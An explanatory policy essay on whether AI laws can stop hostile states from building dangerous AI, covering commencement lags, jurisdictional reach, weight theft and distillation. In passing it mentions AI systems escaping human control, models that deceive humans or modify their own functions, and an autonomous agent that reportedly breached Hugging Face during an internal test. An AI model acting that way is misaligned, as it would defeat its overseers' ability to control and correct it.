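# Can AI regulation stop a hostile state from building dangerous AI before the rules take effect?

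## The objection and what it assumes

Much of the recent debate over AI regulation concerns the most capable systems, which could help someone make a weapon or could escape human control. Nearly every proposal to restrict these systems meets the objection that a law takes years to take effect and doesn't bind other countries, so a hostile state can go on building dangerous AI while the countries that obey the law limit their own development.

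Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of the Canadian House of Commons, put the objection clearly at an ethics committee hearing on 1 December 2025. The witnesses, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture, wanted Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil and start negotiating an international ban. Barrett asked what would happen if Canada restricted development and signed treaties with many countries, but Russia or China stayed out. He worried that adversaries would carry on "while we just watch and hope that things don't get out of hand", and that Canada might then lack the tools to defend itself (*Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, openparliament.ca). Earlier in the hour, another member, Mr Hardy, had asked a simpler question: if Canada slows down, won't other countries take the lead? (*ETHI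 Committee Meeting*, Canadian House of Commons, 2025).

In Washington, the worry is usually about China. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He had given the CNN host Jake Tapper much the same answer days before, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Some people who want regulation agree. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, an AI company that has backed several AI laws, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the argument that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down is "absolutely correct".

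### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the objection looks like this:

1. A law binds people only after a lag.
2. It binds only those within its reach, meaning the persons, firms and states that it can in practice compel.
3. A hostile state can build dangerous AI during the lag or after it.
4. No other instrument stops that state.
5. So regulation cannot prevent the danger, and at best postpones it.

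The lag in step 1 includes the time lawmakers take to notice a problem, agree on it and pass a law. It also includes the commencement lag, the time between a law's adoption and the day its duties become enforceable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the encounter between AI and political institutions to hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He also gives a reason why legislators wait, the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily, so a law written early may miss the real risks.

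Hardly anyone disputes step 2. Alfour himself told the Canadian committee that no single country can mitigate these risks alone, and that no country should bear the economic cost of restrictions while others forge ahead. He and Leahy dispute step 4, which has to hold for export controls on chips, treaties, inspection, sabotage and force, and for all of them in combination. Step 4 is also easy to read as two different claims, that nothing stops the state and that nothing slows it down. The first could be true even if the second is false, and step 5 allows for this by granting that regulation might postpone the danger. Someone could accept all five steps and still want the law, if the extra time were worth having.

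Johnson's version adds the claim, missing from the five steps, that regulation would do harm by costing the United States its lead. This is stronger than claiming that regulation would be futile. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the view that a country gains more security by moving a month faster than it could by using oversight to remove any risk. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, came close to saying this. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as putting the American lead at six to nine months, so that "every month counts".

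Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says this harm version needs three premises, namely that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance. He thinks all three are false. But even if he is right, that doesn't refute the five steps, because none of those steps involves a lead. A country could regulate without harming its own industry and still have no control over a laboratory abroad.

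### The gap in time and the gap in reach

The objection treats two different gaps as one. The gap in time is the period before anyone has to obey a law, while people are still debating it or after it has passed. This gap ends when the duties become enforceable and every firm within the law's reach must comply, and a legislature can shorten it by choosing an earlier date. The gap in reach is the difference between everyone who could build dangerous AI and everyone the law can compel. An earlier date would not close this gap, because the law never applied to foreign governments.

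Two imaginary cases show the difference between when a law takes effect and whom it binds. Suppose a parliament passes a flawless AI law that takes effect within hours. A laboratory in a hostile state is exactly as free as it was the day before. Now suppose a world authority could bind every state, but only after five years. A hostile state would have five years to finish its work and would then have to stop. The worry about what happens "before the rules take effect" fits the world authority well, but it fits an ordinary national law badly because that law never binds the hostile state.

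The delay still matters indirectly when the concern is a foreign government. Companies in the regulating country have things that government wants, such as chips and trained models, and a law can't make them guard or withhold these until it takes effect. Slow legislation is therefore a reason to legislate faster or use existing powers. If the problem is that the law doesn't apply abroad, it makes sense to look for instruments that do. People who complain about the delay often conclude that the law is useless, but that could follow only from its limited reach, and only if step 4 holds.

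### What it takes to build a frontier model

According to step 3, a hostile state can build dangerous AI. Whether it can depends on what building involves. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Leahy told the Canadian committee that researchers grow such a model by feeding vast amounts of data to a neural network and training it with enormous computing power. They do not write it line by line. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are the model once training is finished. In the main stage of training a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, has the network predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this through trillions of words.

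Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token of training text, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

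A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take around 475 years to complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand of them working together would take about 17 days. (These are round numbers chosen for illustration.) Frontier developers therefore buy specialised AI chips by the thousand and house them in data centres, and people debating hostile states keep returning to chips for the same reason. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". A developer also needs good data, a lot of electricity, and researchers who can keep such a large training run from going wrong.

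Unlike the other ingredients, weights are a file. Producing them can take months and a fortune, but copying them is cheap, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than training required. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Leahy drew a contrast with nuclear weapons, where the world is lucky that uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build. He said data centres offer some of the same luck, but the open release of models takes it away. Step 3 is therefore too narrow, because a state that cannot build a frontier model may still be able to get one.

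### Three senses of "dangerous"

"Dangerous AI" can mean a system that could help cause mass casualties, a system that could give one state decisive military power, or a system that could escape human control. The objection is stronger for some of these than for others.

The first danger is mass casualties, and the typical fear is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The risk depends on who holds the model and what it will refuse to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the potential for such misuse depends on which safeguards the developer put in place and how it tested them. A national law can require safeguards of the companies it reaches, which makes it harder for a terrorist to get help from their models. It can't require anything of a hostile state, which will build its own model with whatever safeguards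 it likes, or none. The objection is therefore sound for that state's use of its own model, but it doesn't count against a law aimed at everyone else.

Whether an AI system that gives decisive military power threatens a government depends on who controls it. The objection is most serious here, because a rule that slowed only the home country's developers could help a rival gain that power. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he grants that not building the technology may simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

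Loss of control is a different kind of danger, because a system that nobody controls threatens everybody, whoever built it. Alfour replied to Barrett that if Russia builds a superintelligent system, everyone loses, including Russia, and that the same is true of China and the United States. He conceded that there is "an actual race" before that point, because a state benefits from stronger systems as long as it can still control them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that a government that understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead. It cites North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never fired one at an enemy.

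This reply depends on what the governments concerned believe. The supplement allows that some state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The reply also depends partly on Leahy's definition of superintelligence. He told the committee that the word means AI that surpasses all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and is "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control", which makes it nearly true by definition that no state can profit from it. A government that expects to control what it builds will not think that it is building superintelligence in this sense. It will think it is still in the race that Alfour described, and it may be wrong, because, as Leahy also warned, developers may not recognise the first superintelligent system until later.

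Still, loss of control changes what a national law can achieve. If any developer could lose control of a system, the catastrophe could come from laboratories at home, which a national law can reach, as well as from the foreign ones in Barrett's question. Removing the domestic sources would leave the foreign laboratories, so the law would not prevent the danger, but it would do more than the objection implies.

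### Which hostile state?

Barrett began with Russia and China and ended with "rogue states", but hostile states and rogue states are different. A hostile state treats the regulating country as an adversary, whether or not it obeys international rules. A rogue state openly rejects or secretly breaks rules that most others accept, and North Korea is the standard example. A state that stays out of a treaty has not broken a promise. Hostile states sometimes keep promises to each other. Leahy reminded the committee that in 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a major nuclear treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A hostile state can be held to an agreement that benefits it. A rogue state's signature is worth very little unless others can check what it does and punish it for cheating.

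Which state counts as hostile depends on who is regulating. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts think the American calls to slow down and the American refusals both aim to contain China. Abiri finds a comparable reluctance to regulate in Beijing, though he cautions that the evidence there is more circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. The American and Chinese governments can therefore each point to the other as the hostile state that their own laws will never bind. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives this mutual fear as the usual reason people think no pause would last.

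Adversaries also differ in capability. China is a near-peer of the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The description of *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of the podcast Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, calls the two "really the only two countries that matter right now" in shaping AI's future. Russia, Iran and North Korea are weaker adversaries, and the more likely question for them is whether they can get hold of a model that someone else trained.

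Different measures therefore matter for each kind of state. Restricting chips matters most against a rival with its own AI industry. Against a state without one, it matters more how well companies guard their weights and which models they publish. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, as 80,000 Hours notes, so what Iran or North Korea can download depends on decisions in China as well as in the United States. The difference is greatest for military force. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence, but it is hard to imagine any government applying that precedent to China.

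## How long AI laws take to bind

After people draft and debate a bill, a legislature adopts it, and the duties begin on a date fixed in the text. Enforcement can start later if the text delays the fines. The first penalty comes later still, because a regulator has to find a violation, investigate it and hear the company's side. The commencement lag excludes both the drafting and the wait for a first penalty.

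AI laws can take longer to draft and pass than to take effect once passed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. American states have been quicker. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most capable models, went from introduction to the governor's signature in under nine months, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. A similar Illinois bill, SB 315, took more than seventeen months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

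### When the duties start

Commentators disagree about some of the start dates, so the table below follows the legal texts where possible. The European dates come from Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended it. New York's dates come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The dates for California's SB 53 come from the law firm Alston & Bird. For the states, "adopted" means the day the governor signed.

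| Law and duty | Adopted | Duty starts | Enforceable from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original list of banned practices | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 14 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 26 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | same day | 42 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | same day | 50 |
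| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | same day | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | same day | 12 |
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure statement | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | same day | 6 |
| Illinois SB 315, safety framework and audits | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | same day | 18 |

The European row on general-purpose models matters most here, since those include the frontier models that people worry about. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine those who ignored them. The article that allows fines started to apply with the rest of the Act, on 2 August 2026.

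The Omnibus, a 2026 law, postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. "High-risk" is a legal category for systems such as remote biometric identification or AI safety components in regulated products, which have little to do with mass casualties, decisive military power or loss of control. The postponement therefore does not prove that Europe cannot keep to its timetable for general-purpose models.

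New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amending act set that date, which also appears in the state's statute book, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The version the governor signed in December 2025 was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which fell in March 2026. Palfreyman's advice to in-house lawyers in January to prepare for a 2026 start, in *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (2026), therefore made sense when he gave it. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, wrote in June that the act had already taken effect, which doesn't match the state's text.

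Illinois's requirements take effect in two steps. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. From January 2028, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor annually. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, says lawmakers pushed the effective date back from 2027 to 2028 while negotiating the bill.

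These dates make the states look slower than they are. New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about seventeen times the training run worked out earlier. The companies that train such models also operate in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a de facto national standard. A company that has obeyed California's law since January 2026 has therefore already done much of what New York will require in 2027. The main exception is the Illinois audit, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds nothing like it in the other two states.

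The first penalty could still take some time. Companies that the European Commission's AI Office supervises have a right to see its file before it rules against them. New York's attorney general has to bring a civil action, and can recover at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same caps, and the responsible state agency's first report on safety incidents is not due until January 2029.

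### Turning months into capability

Whether twelve months is a long time depends on what AI developers do in the meantime. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers one way to measure this. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

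2^(*L*/*d*).

Estimates of the doubling time *d* vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at about 7 months since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are near 4 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives "roughly every four months", and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires an 80 percent success rate.

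Take a lag of 24 months, which is how long the Commission had to wait between the AI Act's entry into force and its power to fine developers of general-purpose models. At 4 months per doubling that is 6 doublings, and the horizon grows 64 times. At 7 months it is about 3.4 doublings, or 11 times. A model that could manage one-hour tasks when the law entered into force would have successors that manage tasks of 64 hours, or of 11 hours, by the time anyone could be fined. The lags in the first table, counted from adoption, work out like this:

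| Duty | Lag in months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Illinois, disclosure statement | 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| New York RAISE Act | 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| EU, original bans | 14 | 11 times | 4 times |
| Illinois, framework and audits | 18 | 23 times | 6 times |
| EU, general-purpose models | 26 | 91 times | 13 times |
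| EU, high-risk uses | 42 | about 1,400 times | 64 times |
| EU, high-risk products | 50 | about 5,800 times | about 140 times |

These figures extrapolate a trend, and the bottom rows are not forecasts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so even the 64-hour figure is beyond what it can check. A horizon 64 times as long also doesn't mean 64 times the danger. Still, the choice of doubling time matters less than the choice of lag. Under either assumption, less than one doubling occurs during California's three-month lag, and at least three occur during Europe's 26 months.

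### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Koonin describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for laboratories to share models with federal evaluators and expressly ruled out reading the order as a basis for mandatory licensing. Several bills would go further.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the department would have to issue its rules within 90 days of enactment, and that a company defying an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Ninety days is less time than one doubling takes, even at the faster rate. But the bill was still in committee in late November,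 and a short deadline wouldn't help if the bill's definitions did not cover the dangerous case. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, because it covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others.

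The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Her change matters for the lag because a federal law that displaced state duties before its own took effect would leave developers with fewer duties than they have today.

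Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department exists and has issued safety rules (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for all three, though perhaps not by enough. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and, if President Trump vetoes it, 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, it would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to succeed. Wiblin thinks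 that 60 votes for an AI bill are probably within reach but that 67 for a strong one are not, at current levels of concern. He expects more from attaching AI provisions to bills the President would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and from measures so popular in both parties that a veto would fail. Lau and colleagues point out that the states may also act before Congress does.

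### Why legislators accept a lag, and what shortens it

Legislators set late dates because companies need notice of what the law will require, and technical standards that define what a phrase like "adequate risk management" means in practice. The office that will read the reports also needs staff. The Omnibus attributes its delay to late standards and late national authorities. It argues that keeping the old dates would have raised costs without good reason.

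New York's delay came out of a deal between Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it after the legislature agreed to change it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the later date gives developers more time to work out their duties under the revised text. New York also has to set up an office inside its financial regulator to run the scheme.

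These reasons make sense for a complicated law, but they don't justify four years. Legislators can go faster when they want to. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It took effect three days after publication, compared with twenty for the original AI Act, because Parliament and Council were hurrying to postpone duties that would otherwise have started within the week. The same law added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026, less than five months after adoption.

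American agencies can act faster by issuing an interim final rule. Normally an agency publishes a draft and takes comments before it issues a binding rule, but with good cause it can issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. The Commerce Department did this in November 2026 to restrict the rental of advanced chips through data centres abroad. An agency can issue such a rule only under powers Congress has already given it, and no agency yet has such powers over the safety of frontier models.

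A standstill clause deals with the lag by forbidding an activity until the rules for it are ready, as the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill does. This gives developers a strong reason to want the rules written quickly, whereas under an ordinary law they benefit from delay because they can carry on while the regulator prepares. But a slow or hostile administration could leave the pause in place for years by never setting up the department, which is one reason such a clause is hard to pass.

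Emergency powers like those in the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills speed up the response only to dangers that someone has noticed and reported. A legislature can also write duties in advance that take effect when a model reaches a specified capability. The Sanders and Casar bill does this with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Choosing the trigger is difficult because a test for deceiving humans, if read loosely, might cover models already on sale, while a strict test for weapons design requires evaluators who know how to run it.

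Companies can also comply before they have to. New York's legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them give enough information. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An accord has no built-in delay before it takes effect, but this accord is voluntary, so no regulator can enforce it against a company that stops complying. It is best seen as a way to get auditors hired and procedures running before a law requires them.

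Wiblin advises shortening the drafting by writing good legislation now, so that it is ready before the next shocking incident. He expects the political will to regulate to jump after that incident, perhaps for only a few weeks.

### Whether an announced rule starts a rush

Besides leaving developers unrestricted for a time, the lag before a law takes effect might speed up the work the law was meant to slow. Developers who know that a restriction is coming may hurry to finish before it applies.

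Climate economists have studied the same worry, which Hans-Werner Sinn called the green paradox. If a government announces a heavy carbon tax that starts in ten years, owners of coal and oil have a reason to sell more now, while they can still get a good price. In *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (2014), Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf tested the idea on the American Acid Rain Program, which Congress enacted in 1990 and which began to limit sulphur emissions in 1995. Coal prices did fall between those dates, as Sinn's theory predicts, but they found no evidence that power plants used more high-sulphur coal. They concluded that market conditions and other regulation had prevented the paradox.

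AI laws differ in how much a developer gains by finishing before they take effect. Under the EU's rules on high-risk systems, a company that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That gives companies a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028, though a weak one for software that needs frequent redesign. Developers gain much less by finishing early under New York's law. A company that releases a model on 31 December 2026 avoids the transparency report required at release, but its safety framework has to cover that model from the next day.

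The coal analogy is also imperfect because a mine owner can usually dig faster, whereas frontier developers are already racing each other and are short of chips and electricity, so they may have little room to speed up. A total ban with a distant start date would be the most likely to set off a rush, because developers would gain so much by finishing before it took effect. A standstill clause removes the gap between the law's passage and its start date, although developers could still hurry while Congress debated the bill.

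Nobody seems to have documented a case of a developer speeding up a training run to beat an AI law. Legislators in Albany, Springfield and Brussels have postponed their deadlines, and lobbying for a later date is a much easier way for a company to gain time than hurrying. The closest evidence of a rush concerns hardware. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. Those controls would affect the buyers, but a deadline in New York or Brussels gives a foreign government's own laboratory no such reason to hurry.

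## Whom a national law binds and which routes it closes

A government laboratory in a hostile state can ignore a deadline set in New York or Brussels, because the law that sets it does not apply there. Foreign companies often can't ignore it, because countries regularly make rules for people outside their borders. Who falls outside those rules depends on the grounds a country uses to apply them abroad.

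### Territory, nationality and market access

A state can regulate what anyone does on its territory, so a Chinese engineer who trains a model in California has to follow California law. It can also bind its nationals abroad, as the United States does when it taxes Americans who live in France. Neither power is much use against a foreign company that operates in its own country and sells over the internet.

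Lawmakers use access to their market to regulate companies based abroad. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. It also covers some providers with no European customers, if someone in the EU uses their system's output. Lawyers call this extraterritorial effect. How well it works in practice depends on how much the company wants European customers, because a company that can do without them has little to fear from a European fine.

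Italy's data protection authority ran into this limit in January 2025, when it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of the R1 model, which DeepSeek had published ten days before the order.

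None of these grounds covers a hostile state's military laboratory, which works on that state's own soil, employs its citizens and sells nothing abroad. Under international law, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927, a state may pass laws about events abroad but may not enforce them on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. If Congress outlawed Chinese military AI, the law would not entitle American inspectors to enter a Chinese laboratory. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including Europe's own.

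But a government that wants dangerous AI does not have to build it in that laboratory. It has four routes, and a law would close each one only if certain people obeyed it.

| Route | Who would have to obey | What a domestic law can require |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | The hostile state | Nothing of the state itself, though suppliers may need export licences |
| Stealing weights | The developer and the data centres that hold the weights | Security against spies and disloyal staff |
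| Distilling a rival's model | The developer and the firms that resell access to the model | Customer checks and monitoring |
| Downloading open weights | Every developer that could publish a comparable model | Tests or limits before release, for developers within its reach |

Theft, distillation and downloads all rely on a developer's model. If the developer is subject to the law, the law can affect a hostile state that it does not bind. The delay before the law takes effect does the most harm on these routes. If a spy copies a model's weights a month before a security duty begins, or a developer publishes them a week before a release rule applies, the new rule cannot get them back.

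### Training a model of its own

China can already take this route. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that put China's share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 15 percent and the United States' share at roughly three-quarters. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training.) The data cover only clusters that researchers could identify, so a secret military one would be missing.

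That 15 percent supports several capable companies. In November 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model lagged the leading American ones but showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector. Eight months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces what users see.

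Training such models takes less computing power than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. That is almost exactly the amount used in the training run worked out earlier, in which ten thousand chips ran for about 17 days. Epoch's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about eleven times higher.

Russia has companies that train language models, chiefly Sberbank and Yandex, but no public evidence shows that either is near the frontier. Some Russian developers start from the weights of Chinese models. T-Bank, for instance, built T-pro 2.0 on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.

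Iran is further behind. It unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, and sanctions limit what hardware it can buy openly. But its hackers use American models. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, Google's Threat Intelligence Group (2025) found that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers it tracked.

North Korea's universities publish AI research, but nobody outside the country has shown that it can train anything like a frontier model. It is much better at hacking. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Google also found North Koreans using Gemini to help IT workers apply for jobs at Western companies under false identities, which is one way to place an insider at a company they want to steal from.

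The route that a national law cannot close at all is a hostile state building its own model, and the worry there is mostly about China. Russia might be able to build a weaker model, while Iran and North Korea would probably have to take somebody else's.

### Stealing weights

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues studied this danger for the research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states when they make a particular model a top priority. They advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and plan for disloyal employees. They concluded that protection against the strongest states would take much more investment over several years.

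Security rules can work even if a hostile state ignores them, because they apply to developers, whom a domestic law can compel. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models and to follow what they publish. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. But neither law specifies which attackers the defences must withstand, so a company could plausibly comply with defences that stop criminal gangs but not a foreign intelligence service.

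It is unknown how often states have stolen a frontier model's weights, and no company or government seems to have publicly confirmed a case. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the nearest criminal case, in which the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files concerned Google's chips and data centres. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and about a week later a copy was circulating online.

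The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful spy keeps quiet and a robbed company has reasons to do the same. But without a confirmed case, nobody can say how much a security law would have prevented so far. The argument for such a law rests on the harm a theft would do, since a thief would get the whole model at once and could strip out its safeguards.

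### Distilling a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one many questions or tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn how to work through a problem as well as the final answer. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

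In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

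On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three that Anthropic had already accused. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

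None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reports, though Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the claims as lacking "any actual evidence" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. In September, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the accusations (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

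The ministry's point about timing somewhat weakens the claim that a company copied a whole model in a few weeks, but it matters less if distillation mainly improves the last stages of training. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 10 trillion in the earlier training example. That is too little text to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could still teach a good deal to a model that already works.

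It is unclear how much these models learned through distillation. The American companies have not published their server logs, and they have a commercial interest in the accusation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The Chinese state's role is also uncertain, since the advisory says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

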